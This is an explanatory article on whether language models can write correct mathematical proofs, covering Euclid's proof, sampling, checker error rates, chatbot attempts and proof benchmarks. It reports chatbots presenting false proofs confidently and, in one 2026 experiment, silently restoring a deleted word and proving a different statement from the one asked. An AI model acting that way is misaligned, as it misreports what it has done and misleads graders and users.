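# Can language models reliably write correct mathematical proofs? Generation, repeated sampling and checking by hand

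## What counts as a proof and how a language model writes one

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement must hold in every case it covers, given assumptions that mathematicians already accept. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in the form of such an argument on request. If a user asks for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the model produces a few paragraphs within seconds, using words such as "suppose", "therefore" and "contradiction" where a proof normally would. Whether those paragraphs are a proof depends on which of two senses of the word is meant.

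### Formal proofs and prose proofs

The stricter sense of proof goes back about a hundred years to the mathematician David Hilbert. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates his definition, in which a proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Every statement Aᵢ either belongs to a fixed set of axioms or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and the implication Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. A statement is provable if it is the last statement in such a sequence.

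A computer can check such a sequence by comparing strings of symbols, so whether it counts as a proof doesn't depend on the reader. In *Formal Proof*, Hales proves 1 + 1 = 2 in nearly this style. If S(n) stands for the number after n, the proof is 1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2, where each equality uses either the definition of a numeral or a clause of the definition of addition. But proofs in this style can be too long to be practical. Hales cites a calculation for the system of Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who set out to found their subject on set theory, in which writing the number 1 takes over 4 trillion primitive symbols. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article in Hilbert's format.

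Mathematicians publish proofs as prose with symbols in it. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues (2022) compare the two senses of proof and define the practical one as "a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader". They also give the usual defence of this definition, which is that a reader may ask why any step holds and the author answers with smaller steps. The reader may question those too, until the argument reaches the axioms or results that others have already established.

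Philosophers call the idea behind this defence the Standard View. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote a version by Jeremy Avigad, one of its main defenders. Avigad holds that a correct prose proof can "with enough work" be turned into a formal derivation, so judging the prose correct means judging that such a derivation exists, even though the prose doesn't contain it.

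Turning a prose proof into a formal one can take considerable work. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) compares the prose and formal proofs of one recent result, the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The prose proof runs to about 13,000 words and has seventeen labelled theorems, lemmas and similar statements. The formal proof, written in the language of the proof checker Lean, has at least 910 declarations. Prose proofs leave out routine steps, but they can also have real gaps. Hales points to the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, which constructs an equilateral triangle from two circles, each passing through the other's centre. Euclid assumes that the circles meet, but the axioms do not guarantee it.

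Weatherall and Wolfson review several critics who think the Standard View misdescribes what proofs are for. Yehuda Rav argued that formalising a proof removes its meaning, because the result is no longer about groups or manifolds, only about symbols under rules. Michael Detlefsen objected that mathematicians seldom formalise their proofs, either when they present them or later. Weatherall and Wolfson themselves hold that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable, but they grant that mathematicians can generally turn a correct prose proof into a formally correct one. We can therefore define "correct" without settling whether people must understand a proof. A prose proof is correct if every step follows from earlier steps and known results, and a competent mathematician could supply whatever the prose omits.

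### Euclid's proof and a mistake that resembles it

The theorem about primes is a good example because its proof takes only a few lines, and one of them is easy to get wrong. A prime is an integer above 1 whose only positive divisors are 1 and itself. Euclid states, in the translation used in Siegmund-Schultze's *Euclid's Proof of the Infinitude of Primes*, that primes "are more than any assigned multitude of prime numbers". In modern terms, every finite list of primes leaves out at least one prime.

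The proof needs one lemma: every integer above 1 has a prime divisor. Let n be an integer above 1. If n is prime, it is its own prime divisor. Otherwise, n has a divisor b strictly between 1 and n. If b is not prime, it has a smaller divisor c above 1, which also divides n, and the same argument applies to c. A decreasing sequence of positive integers must end, so this process eventually reaches a prime that divides n. Euclid proves the lemma for composite numbers in *Proposition 31* of Book VII, where he uses this principle about decreasing sequences but never states it.

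The main argument then has four steps.

1. *Construction.* Take any finite list of primes p₁, p₂, …, pᵣ, and let P = p₁p₂⋯pᵣ + 1.
2. *Use of the lemma.* P is an integer above 1, so some prime q divides it.
3. *The prime is new.* Suppose q were on the list. Then q would divide the product p₁p₂⋯pᵣ. It also divides P, so it would divide the difference of the two, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so q is not on the list.
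4. *Conclusion.* The list lacks the prime q. Since the list was arbitrary, no finite list contains all the primes.

Euclid's own text is looser than this. It treats only three primes, A, B and C, and takes their least common multiple where modern versions take the product. Veldman (2021), in *Intuitionism*, remarks that Euclid expects the reader to pick up the general idea from the example. Caldwell, in *Euclid's Proof of the Infinitude of Primes (c. 300 BC)*, thinks that such a proof by example would be unacceptable today, though Euclid clearly understood the general case.

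The common misreading concerns step 2. The lemma provides a prime q that divides P. It does not make P itself prime, and q need not even be large: from the list 3, 5 the construction gives P = 16, and the new prime is 2. Many people nevertheless come away believing that the product of the first few primes, plus one, is always prime. Small cases encourage them. *Euclid's proof that there are an infinite number of primes* lists the values:

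| Product of the first primes, plus one | Value | Prime? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 1 | 3 | yes |
| 2·3 + 1 | 7 | yes |
| 2·3·5 + 1 | 31 | yes |
| 2·3·5·7 + 1 | 211 | yes |
| 2·3·5·7·11 + 1 | 2311 | yes |
| 2·3·5·7·11·13 + 1 | 30031 | no, 59·509 |
| 2·3·5·7·11·13·17 + 1 | 510511 | no, 19·97·277 |

The sixth line refutes the claim but is consistent with Euclid's argument, since 59 and 509 are both primes that are not in the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13.

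The misreading has a precursor in G. H. Hardy's 1908 textbook, which makes grading harder. Hardy argues by contradiction. He assumes that there are only finitely many primes, notes that none of them divides P, and concludes that P "is therefore itself prime", contrary to the assumption. Siegmund-Schultze defends the logic but criticizes the teaching. If the list held every prime, then by the lemma a number that none of them divides could not be composite, so Hardy's conclusion follows from the false assumption, but a student who states it without that assumption is making a false claim.

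DeDeo and Duede give a similar text as their example of a flawed proof. It supposes a largest prime N, lets M be the product of all the numbers up to N, plus one, observes that no number from 2 to N divides M, and continues, "Therefore M is prime." They mark that sentence as the error, and they are right if it rests only on the sentence before it. For N = 5, M is 121, which no number from 2 to 5 divides but which equals 11·11. If the writer is also relying on the supposition that no prime exceeds N, the step is valid and the text just leaves out the reason. The wording is the same in both cases, so a grader has to decide how much to read into it. Both kinds of version are common in the sort of text language models learn from. Michael Hardy and Catherine Woodgold compared the proof as it appears in more than 100 English textbooks, according to a review of their article *Prime simplicity* (2010),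 and found considerable variety and some odd claims.

### How the model produces its text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In their opening example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the", with the rest going to other words. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back into the model. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. The most common models work this way, from left to right with each token conditioned on everything before it, and are called autoregressive.

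The probability of a whole text is then a product. The chance of getting "all the" as the next two words is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a text of T tokens w₁, …, w_T the rule is

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1}),

where the bar means "given". A proof of five hundred tokens comes out of five hundred such draws.

This is why two runs on the same prompt differ. Two independent draws from the distribution in the example would agree on the first word only about a third of the time. Once they disagree, each run computes its later distributions from a different text. One run may open with "Suppose there are only finitely many primes" and the other with "Let p₁, …, pᵣ be any finite list of primes", and they then continue with different proofs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains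 that a temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged and higher values flatten it. Near zero, almost all the probability moves to the most likely token and the choice becomes deterministic, so a second run repeats the first, including any mistakes.

The sampling step is arithmetic on a list of probabilities, and it doesn't test whether a new line follows from the last one. Suppose a model has written "P is not divisible by any prime on the list, so". It could continue with "P is prime" or with "every prime divisor of P is missing from the list". Both are common in the literature, so both may have substantial probability, and the program picks between them with a random number.

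Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, traces this to training. Basic training adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the probability of the texts in a large corpus, and no term in that objective refers to truth. Hence a high probability "means typical, not correct". Aboulalaâ goes further and writes that nothing in the model represents whether a statement is correct. The argument supports the claim about the objective and the draw but does not settle what happens inside the network that computes the probabilities. Most printed proofs are correct, so a network that predicts them well may have to track, in some form, what follows from what. How far it does so is an empirical question that a reader of the finished text cannot answer from the procedure alone.

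Reasoning models, which most developers now use for mathematics, add scratch work and training by reward. The model generates the scratch work before the answer, often at many times the length of the final proof, and can use it to try an approach, test a small case and abandon a line that fails. A comment under the essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* cites this ability to revise against the claim that errors can only multiply with length. In training by reward, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes texts like the high-scoring ones more probable. This ties the probabilities to correctness much more closely than imitation does, but only as closely as the scores track correctness. The model still generates the final proof one sampled token at a time, and the sampler still doesn't check any of it.

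### Rates for the writer and the checker

Because a language model's output is random, the natural measure of a model is how often its proofs are correct. An attempt is one complete proof text. For example, a model might make 100 attempts at the same theorem, of which 20 are correct. A checker (a person or a program) reads all 100 without knowing which are correct, and accepts 18 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones. The terms below describe the model and checker together.

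| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (p) | probability that a single attempt is correct; benchmarks report its average as pass@1 | 20% |
| Coverage, or pass@k | probability that at least one of k attempts is correct | 67% for k = 5 |
| False acceptance rate (f) | probability that the checker accepts a wrong proof | 8 of 80, or 10% |
| False rejection rate (r) | probability that the checker rejects a correct proof | 2 of 20, or 10% |
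| Precision | share of accepted proofs that are correct | 18 of 26, or 69% |

The coverage figure comes from 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which holds when the attempts are independent draws with the same p. It doesn't account for checking, so one of the five attempts may be correct without anyone being able to tell which. Precision also depends on how often the checker rejects correct proofs (r) and accepts incorrect ones (f). It equals p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f].

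In the example, the checker catches nine wrong proofs in ten, but only 69% of the proofs the checker accepts are correct, because wrong proofs outnumber correct ones four to one. People tend to expect about 90%. If the checker is equally accurate on a harder theorem, with a success rate of 2%, the share of accepted proofs that are correct (the precision) falls to about 16%.

A model's reliability is a separate question from whether to accept a particular proof. Researchers estimate reliability, the success rate p for theorems of a given kind, by grading many attempts and counting the correct ones. A low p does not weaken a proof that someone has verified. If a model that fails 99 times in 100 prints the four steps above, a reader who follows them has the same grounds for believing the theorem as a reader of a good textbook. A success rate of 99% gives a reason to expect that an unread proof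 is correct, much as an author's reputation does, but that reason applies equally to the one proof in a hundred that is wrong.

Knowing that a theorem is true does not show whether a particular text proves it, which is the only thing left to check when the theorem comes from a textbook. Proof checkers accepted formal proofs of Euclid's theorem long ago, but DeDeo and Duede point out that this does not show whether the prose containing "Therefore M is prime" is a correct proof. A formal proof establishes the theorem, but it confirms a given prose proof only if their steps correspond.

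## What models produced when asked for elementary proofs

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, at least two groups asked a chatbot to prove that there are infinitely many primes and published the results. Both asked for verse, and the proofs are easy to grade because each couplet holds roughly one step of the argument. The models are long obsolete, and we can infer little about current ones from their mistakes, but the texts are short enough to check in full and few later attempts at this theorem are in print.

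### Euclid's theorem in verse

Punya Mishra, an educator who had written a verse proof of the theorem in 2010, asked ChatGPT for one in February 2023. He published three replies in *ChatGPT3 writes a Mathematical Proof (in verse)*.

The first reply supposes that there is a largest prime P, squares it to get N, and asserts that N + 1 "must also be prime", which would be a contradiction because N + 1 is larger than P. But N + 1 is composite whenever P is odd, because P² + 1 is then even and greater than 2. For example, P = 3 gives 10. The poem's reason is that the number is "a product of just two", which would make it composite if it were true. The charitable reading that makes Hardy's version of the proof valid does not work here, because the construction ensures only that P does not divide P² + 1, and smaller primes still might.

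Mishra saw that the line made no sense and asked for a correction. The second reply begins with something close to Euclid's lemma, that every number has a prime factor. This is followed by the claim that the list of primes "goes on, it's never confined", which is the theorem to be proved.

The lemma alone doesn't prove that there are infinitely many primes. Gasarch (2023), in *How do proofs that primes are infinite fail?*, suggests trying a proof in a number system that has only finitely many primes to see where it breaks. One of his examples is the set of fractions with odd denominators. There, 3 has a reciprocal, 1/3, so it behaves like the number 1 and doesn't count as a prime, and neither does any other odd number. The only prime left is 2, apart from its multiples by such numbers. Everything in the system that is neither zero nor invertible still has a prime factor, so the poem's premise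 holds but its conclusion is false. Euclid's proof breaks at its second step because the list containing only 2 gives 2 + 1 = 3, which no prime in the system divides. Euclid's lemma rules this out among the ordinary integers.

Mishra then typed, "That's not a proof, I want the proof in verse form." The third reply contains Euclid's argument. Its lines do the following:

1. They name a list of primes p₁, …, pₙ, "of which there are infinitely many". This states the theorem before proving it, and it clashes with a list that stops at pₙ.
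2. They suppose, for contradiction, that the list is finite.
3. They multiply the primes together and add one to get N.
4. They state that no prime on the list divides N. This is true, but the reason (each leaves remainder 1) is missing.
5. They conclude that some prime outside the list divides N. This is the lemma, correctly used, with no claim that N is itself prime.
6. They point out the contradiction.

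The claim in the first line looks circular, but no later line relies on it. Removing it and adding the missing remainder argument gives a proof. A strict grader might still take off marks for the claim and the omission.

Mishra prompted this reply by rejecting the second text, without mentioning a product, naming a missing step or offering any other mathematics. He could tell that the second text proved nothing because he already knew a proof. If he had stopped at the first reply, he would have had a false argument for a true theorem. The model generated the third text with the two failures and his complaint in its context, so the three replies are not independent attempts, and one success in three is not an estimate of the model's success rate.

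A few weeks later, researchers at Microsoft led by Sébastien Bubeck published a report on GPT-4, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They too had asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes. Mishra noticed the coincidence and reprinted the result. The first four lines only introduce Euclid. The next lines assume a finite list of all the primes, multiply them and add one. In the poem, the resulting number has no prime factors, although every number has a prime that divides it, which is a contradiction. The proof is correct, though it omits the same reason as ChatGPT's third attempt. "Every number" should exclude 1, but this doesn't affect the proof because the number in question is larger than 1.

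The Microsoft researchers also asked for the proof as a dialogue in the style of Shakespeare. One speaker promises to build a number Q, "larger than P and prime too", from the primes up to P, and the other agrees that "Q must be a prime" because no smaller prime divides it. This follows if P is assumed to be the last prime, but without that assumption the claim fails as early as P = 13. Because the first speaker says Q is prime before giving any reason, the dialogue reads more like the common mistake than like Hardy's proof. A careful grader could fail it, although the same model also produced a clean proof of the theorem.

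### Other early attempts

In Math Scholar's *Can ChatGPT prove math theorems?* (2023), the mathematician David Bailey tried ChatGPT on four theorems with harder proofs. To prove that π is irrational, ChatGPT assumed that π is a fraction, so its decimals would repeat, and then stated that they don't. But as far as he knows, the only way to prove that they don't is to prove first that π is irrational. To prove that every polynomial equation has a complex root, ChatGPT used induction on the degree, dividing the polynomial by x − r. That division lowers the degree only if r is a root, and the proof was supposed to show that a root exists. ChatGPT's attempt to prove that π is transcendental (not a root of any polynomial with rational coefficients) began by assuming the opposite, but ended by contradicting "our original assumption that π is transcendental".

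He was less critical of the fourth text, on the impossibility of trisecting most angles with ruler and compass. He called it superficially correct, with the hard steps hidden behind phrases such as "using Galois theory". His assessment doesn't mention that the text also wrongly claims that x³ + x² = y² has no solution in rational numbers. One solution is x = 3 and y = 6, since 27 + 9 = 36.

The theorems in all of these cases were true. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, records a proof of a false statement in *ChatGPT addresses certain problems involving prime numbers*. Alley Stoughton had asked ChatGPT whether any two primes differ by exactly 3. The only such pair is 2 and 5, because one of any two integers that differ by 3 is even, and 2 is the only even prime. ChatGPT listed 2 and 5 along with 3 and 6, 5 and 8, 11 and 14, and 17 and 20, and added an unrequested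 proof that there are infinitely many such pairs. The proof starts from a pair of primes p and p + 3, so a reader can test each step with p = 2.

| Step in ChatGPT's proof | With p = 2 and p + 3 = 5 |
|---|---|
| p + 6 cannot also be prime, by Bertrand's postulate | 8 is indeed composite, but the postulate (there is a prime between n and 2n) doesn't show it |
| So p + 6 is a product of two primes, q and r | False: 8 = 2·2·2 |
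| p < q and p < r | False: the only prime that divides 8 is 2 |
| So q or r equals p + 3 | False: 5 does not divide 8 |
| This gives another pair of primes | It would not: p + 3 belongs to the pair the proof started from |

Stoughton's objections helped less than Mishra's. When she asked whether it was sure about the other pairs, ChatGPT withdrew 3 and 6, saying that "3 is not prime", and repeated 5 and 8. It correctly answered no when she asked whether 8 is prime, and factored it. When she asked about 5 and 8 again, it apologised, agreed that they were not a pair, and printed a new list with 5 and 8 in second place. One plausible reason for the difference is that there was a standard text Mishra's model could produce once he had rejected the alternatives, whereas no correct proof of Stoughton's false statement exists.

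These anecdotes don't provide a success rate. Welleck, Liu and colleagues (2022) made the earliest substantial measurement of one for prose proofs in *NATURALPROVER*. They trained versions of GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on about 12,500 theorems and proofs from ProofWiki, a volunteer-maintained collection. They then tested these versions on 100 other theorems, which they chose because they could recall each one from its title and sketch a proof. Fifteen mathematics students at the University of Washington graded the output. For each proof, a student read the reference proof, marked the model's proof step by step, and then scored the whole from 0 to 5, where 4 or 5 counted as correct and 3 or more as useful.

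| Version of the model | Correct | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on theorems and proofs only | 13% | 20% |
| Also sees titles of relevant results found by a search program | 24% | 32% |
| Also sees titles of the results that the human proof cites | 24% | 35% |
| The same, with a step-by-step search that favours proofs using those titles | 32% | 45% |

The 32% is therefore for a model that had been told which results to use, on theorems that the researchers acknowledge may be fairly easy. It got 48% of proofs with up to four steps right, and 15.6% of longer ones. About 28% of its steps contained a faulty equation or derivation, some as simple as 24 = 2³. But it correctly proved that an even integer plus 5 is odd, and it cannot have copied the human proof on ProofWiki, which had an error. Welleck and colleagues also found correct proofs that followed the template of a proof in the training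 set, with the details changed to suit the new theorem.

### Why a correct proof of Euclid's theorem is weak evidence

Bubeck later said of the rhyming proof, "At that point, I was like: What is going on?", a remark Mishra quotes from *The New York Times*. The verse was presumably new, but the argument appears in many textbooks and web pages. In *Mathematical reasoning and the computer* (2025), written in 2023, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard expects ChatGPT to produce Euclid's proof simply because it learned from the internet. He also expects some confusion about the case where the product plus one is composite, since proofs on the internet are often confused there too.

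A correct proof of Euclid's theorem is little evidence that a model can reason about primes, because a model that can only reproduce familiar text with small changes would probably produce one too. A better test is a question that the two kinds of model would answer differently. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes the usual way to construct one, which is to make a small edit that changes the meaning of a familiar problem. A model that relies on memory will tend to give the old answer, while one that works the problem out should adapt.

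Buzzard suggests asking for a proof that infinitely many primes end in 7, which is true but much harder to prove. A tempting but flawed proof takes a list of such primes, multiplies them, and forms ten times the product plus 7. The result ends in 7, but its prime factors need not. For example, the list containing only 17 gives 177 = 3 · 59, where the final 7 comes from 3 × 9 = 27. According to Buzzard, the ChatGPT of 2023 confidently claimed that one of the prime factors must end in 7, as a first-year student might. He thought it might try the same strategy if asked to show that infinitely many even numbers end in 7, though none do.

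Two easier variants use remainders on division by 4. Every odd prime has the form 4k + 1 or 4k + 3, and there are infinitely many of each. The two proofs seem as if they should be nearly identical.

For primes of the form 4k + 3, Euclid's trick works with a small change. Take any finite list p₁, …, pₙ of such primes and let

N = 4p₁p₂⋯pₙ − 1.

This number leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, so it is odd and all its prime factors are odd. If they all had the form 4k + 1, their product would too, because the remainders would multiply to 1. So at least one prime factor q has the form 4k + 3. Subtracting as in Euclid's proof shows that q is not on the list. From the list 3, 7, 11 we get N = 923 = 13·71, and the new prime of the form 4k + 3 is 71.

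The obvious adaptation to primes of the form 4k + 1 is to use 4p₁p₂⋯pₙ + 1, which does leave remainder 1. But a product of two numbers with remainder 3 also leaves remainder 1, since 3 × 3 = 9. The list containing only 5 gives 4·5 + 1 = 21 = 3·7, and neither factor has the form 4k + 1. The argument needs a different number,

N = (2p₁p₂⋯pₙ)² + 1,

and one more idea. Write x for 2p₁p₂⋯pₙ and let q be any prime factor of N, which is odd because N is odd. Since q divides x² + 1, the number x² leaves the same remainder as −1 on division by q, and x⁴ the same remainder as 1. So 4 is the smallest power of x that leaves remainder 1. Fermat's little theorem says that x to the power q − 1 also leaves remainder 1, and that forces q − 1 to be a multiple of 4. Hence every prime factor of N has the form 4k + 1, and none is on the list, by the same subtraction as before. The list containing only 17 gives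 34² + 1 = 1157 = 13·89, and both factors have the right form.

A model that copies the surface pattern of the Euclid-style proof for primes of the form 4k + 3 will change the minus sign to a plus and claim that the resulting number must have a prime factor of the form 4k + 1. The number 21 is a counterexample, since it equals 4 × 5 + 1 but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both have the form 4k + 3. A correct proof is weaker evidence than this error, because both variants are standard textbook material and probably appear many times in a current model's training data.

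*Beyond Memorization* (2026) reports a similar test from the theory of computation. Several models had to design an automaton, a simple machine that reads a string letter by letter and accepts or rejects it. All of them scored 100% on a familiar exercise with a condition on the third-last letter. The new version moved the condition to the fourth-last letter and also forbade the string "bb" before an "a". All the models, including GPT-5.1, failed it when asked directly. *Beyond Memorization* attributes the success on the familiar exercise to retrieving a pattern. But the new exercise is also harder. A machine that remembers the last four letters, each an "a" or a "b", has to track 16 combinations instead of 8, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with memorization.

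### A familiar exercise with a word missing

An experiment from May 2026 avoids that objection, because the researchers edited an exercise in a way that made it easier. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots. One exercise in their course is to prove or disprove that multiplying an irrational number by a nonzero rational number always gives an irrational result. The statement is true, and the proof takes a few lines. They deleted "rational" from "nonzero rational number", which made the statement false, because √2 times √2 is 2.

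ChatGPT and Gemini answered that the statement was true. The reply that Alexander and colleagues print restores the missing word without comment and proves the original theorem by contradiction. The steps are the usual ones, but they prove a different statement from the one in the question. A grader who checked only whether each line follows from the last would accept the proof.

The researchers then tried homoglyphs, characters that look like ordinary ones to a person but have a different computer code. They rewrote the exercise to ask about the product of 7x and y, using a lookalike for the 7, and ChatGPT proved the result for x times y. In a well-known puzzle, the reader starts with an 8-gallon jug of water and must measure out 4 gallons using empty 5-gallon and 3-gallon jugs. The researchers replaced the 8 with a lookalike of 6, but Gemini still started from 8 gallons. The puzzle can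 also be solved from 6 gallons, but by different pourings: filling the 5-gallon jug, filling the 3-gallon jug from it, and pouring those 3 gallons back into the first jug.

The lookalikes are the weaker evidence, because a model that receives an unknown symbol instead of "6" has to guess what it means. In one reply, ChatGPT said that a couple of symbols seemed not to have displayed correctly, then solved what it took to be a standard series. The guesses are still informative, since the models filled in the textbook's value. The missing word is harder to excuse, because the edited sentence made sense and contained only ordinary characters. Someone who knows the textbook might also assume a slip, but would normally say so, especially when asked to "prove or disprove". Alexander and colleagues describe this reply as common but don't give a count or identify the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini,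 so the result shows that this can happen with systems in use in 2026, but not how often.

### The square root of 2 in an unfamiliar language

Another way to make recall harder is to keep the theorem and change the language of the proof. The standard proof that √2 is irrational is about as widely printed as Euclid's. Suppose p² = 2q² for natural numbers p and q with no common factor above 1. Then p² is even, so p is even, and p = 2r for some natural number r. Substituting gives 2r² = q², so q is also even, which contradicts the assumption that p and q have no common factor above 1.

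In *Case study*, Mesnard, Payet and Vanhoof (2026) wanted this proof in the language of LPTP, a little-used proof checker for logic programs. They found no LPTP proof of the theorem online. They wrote the main argument themselves and left its supporting lemmas blank. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the LPTP manual and two libraries of examples, and asked it to fill in the lemmas. Whenever LPTP rejected a proof, they sent Claude the first incorrect step LPTP had reported.

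Their first table lists ten statements. Claude proved six directly, including 2² = 4, and two more after LPTP caught wrong steps and Claude revised them. One of those two says that if 4n = 2p then 2n = p. The researchers proved the main theorem themselves. The remaining lemma, which Claude did not prove at first, says that if p² is even then p is even. This is the central step of the prose proof, though most textbooks cover it in half a sentence. After Claude had proved ten further facts about odd and even numbers, the researchers gave it the hint that p is either even or odd, and that if p is odd then so is p². Claude then produced a proof that LPTP accepted.

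The hint is the textbook argument for why p must be even, and Claude could almost certainly have recited it in English. The difficulty may have come from LPTP's notation or from the facts available at that point. Still, being able to recite the familiar proof did not mean Claude could rebuild it from smaller pieces in a new setting. The lemmas were not especially demanding. Two conventional theorem-proving programs, which contain no language model, proved five of the ten statements on the first list and nine of the twelve on the second, with 20 seconds for each.

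Mesnard and colleagues contributed more than Mishra did with his rejection. When they continued with the newer Claude Opus 4.6, its plan was to show that a program searching for a fraction equal to √2 stops and reports failure. They had to explain that the search never ends, so the most that can be proved is that it never succeeds. Claude then found three connecting lemmas and completed that proof.

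### Newer models on textbook theorems

Recall cannot fully explain the proofs that current frontier models produce. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, when no disproof had been published. For textbook theorems, the more practical question is how often these models produce correct proofs.

Bailey (2026), in *Experience using AI software to prove Euler sum results*, recalls that he asked the Chinese model DeepSeek to prove his four theorems of 2023 in February 2025 and got coherent, if terse, proofs of three. In February 2026 he tested models on less familiar results, formulas for infinite sums that he and two colleagues had recently proved and that he considered suitable for a good student. The models did worse on these. A free version of ChatGPT relied on a "known identity" whose two sides came to about −7.06 and −1.28 when he put in numbers. Gemini 3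 Pro reached a correct final formula from a line that was wrong by a factor of more than 94. The formula was known in advance, so reaching it is no evidence that the steps lead to it.

He also found the paid models clearly better than the free ones, which is a reason to be careful with any claim about "ChatGPT". In a small example from the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the free version missed a few cases of an easy problem, while a paid version wrote a program that tried all the possibilities and found all seven solutions. A reader then reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking had solved it too.

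Results on exercises from graduate textbooks show a similar spread. Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026), in *GTBench*, gave five models eleven proof problems in graph theory. GPT-5 scored 82%, and Llama 3.3, an older open model, scored zero when human experts did the grading. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses a textbook on randomized algorithms and reports competent but inconsistent proofs. A model graded the proofs, and the researchers accepted its grades if people disagreed with no more than 20% of a sample, which leaves a wide margin of error around any success rate.

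The closest thing to a test of elementary theorems with repeated attempts is *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (November 2026), in which Li, Zhou and colleagues had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, the model saw the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite, but not Euclid's proof. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole work three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

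A model judge flagged 29 of the 1,395 Opus proofs as wrong, and two mathematically trained members of the team confirmed errors in 26, or 1.9% of all the Opus proofs. The other three were false alarms, in which the judge had faulted the proof for omitting a case that the printed proof covers but the proposition doesn't mention. Opus proved every proposition in at least one of its three runs, failing twice on four propositions and once on eighteen. The failures were therefore mostly due to chance, though they occurred on the harder propositions, whose printed proofs average 755 words. The judge found no errors in the 930 proofs by the two newer models.

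These figures probably make the models look slightly better than they are. Li and colleagues told the judge to treat a proof as valid unless it could document a definite fault. People checked 18 of the proofs it passed and found them all valid, but that is a small sample, and the 1.9% excludes any wrong proofs the judge missed. Even so, the difference from the 32% of 2022 is far too large for lenient grading to explain.

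The models were not reciting Thomas Heath's standard English translation of Euclid, although they may have drawn on some of the many other treatments in print. For each proof, the researchers compared the earlier results it cites with those Heath cites. The average overlap (results cited by both, as a share of results cited by either) was about 0.37 between a model and Heath, but about 0.68 between two runs of Opus. Roughly 27% of the Opus proofs took a substantially different route. For Proposition 18 of Book V, for example, Heath's proof is by contradiction and uses three earlier theorems. The model cited none of them and worked directly from the definition of proportion.

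The infinitude of primes is Proposition 20 of Book IX, so the study's public data include five recent proofs of it, three by Opus 4.6 and one by each of the others. Li and colleagues report no separate result for that proposition. No one appears to have published a more direct test, in which a current model proves Euclid's theorem many times and people grade every attempt. Five proofs are too few to replace that test. A model with a 90% success rate would get all five right 59% of the time, and one with a 99% success rate would do so 95% of the time. Thirty attempts would make the two much easier to tell apart, because the weaker model would get them all right only about 4% of the time.

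## Whether errors pile up as a proof gets longer

Claude Opus 4.6 got some of Euclid's propositions wrong, and the printed proofs of those propositions are long. A longer proof gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has argued since at least 2023 that autoregressive language models are "doomed" for this reason.

### LeCun's formula

In the lecture slides LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, all possible texts form a tree that branches at every token, and the correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any one token leaves the smaller tree. A text of n tokens is then correct with probability

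P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ,

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". With e = 0.001, or one bad token in a thousand, a 600-token proof is correct with probability 0.55 and a 5,000-token proof with probability 0.007.

| e | 600 tokens | 5,000 tokens | Length at which half the texts are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | practically 0 | 69 tokens |
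| 1 in 1,000 | 55% | 0.7% | 693 tokens |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94% | 61% | 6,931 tokens |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.4% | 95% | 69,314 tokens |

A supporter of LeCun quoted in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* complains that halving the error rate, a great achievement, "merely doubles" the length a model can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, see the same arithmetic as good news. Raising per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% hardly changes scores on short tasks, but it lets a model manage tasks ten times as long.

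The algebra is correct, so any dispute has to be about its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). According to the trade site PPC Land, his September 2025 slides state this assumption next to the formula. He has not changed his conclusion, and Brown University (2026) reported in April that he was still calling for a new approach in place of training on text.

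### Independence and a constant rate

Independence matters less than this concession suggests. Let e₁ be the probability that the first token is wrong, e₂ the probability that the second is wrong given that the first was right, and so on. The probability that the whole text is right is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)⋯(1 − eₙ), no matter how the errors depend on each other. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, set the argument up this way and get LeCun's formula by assuming these rates are all about equal.

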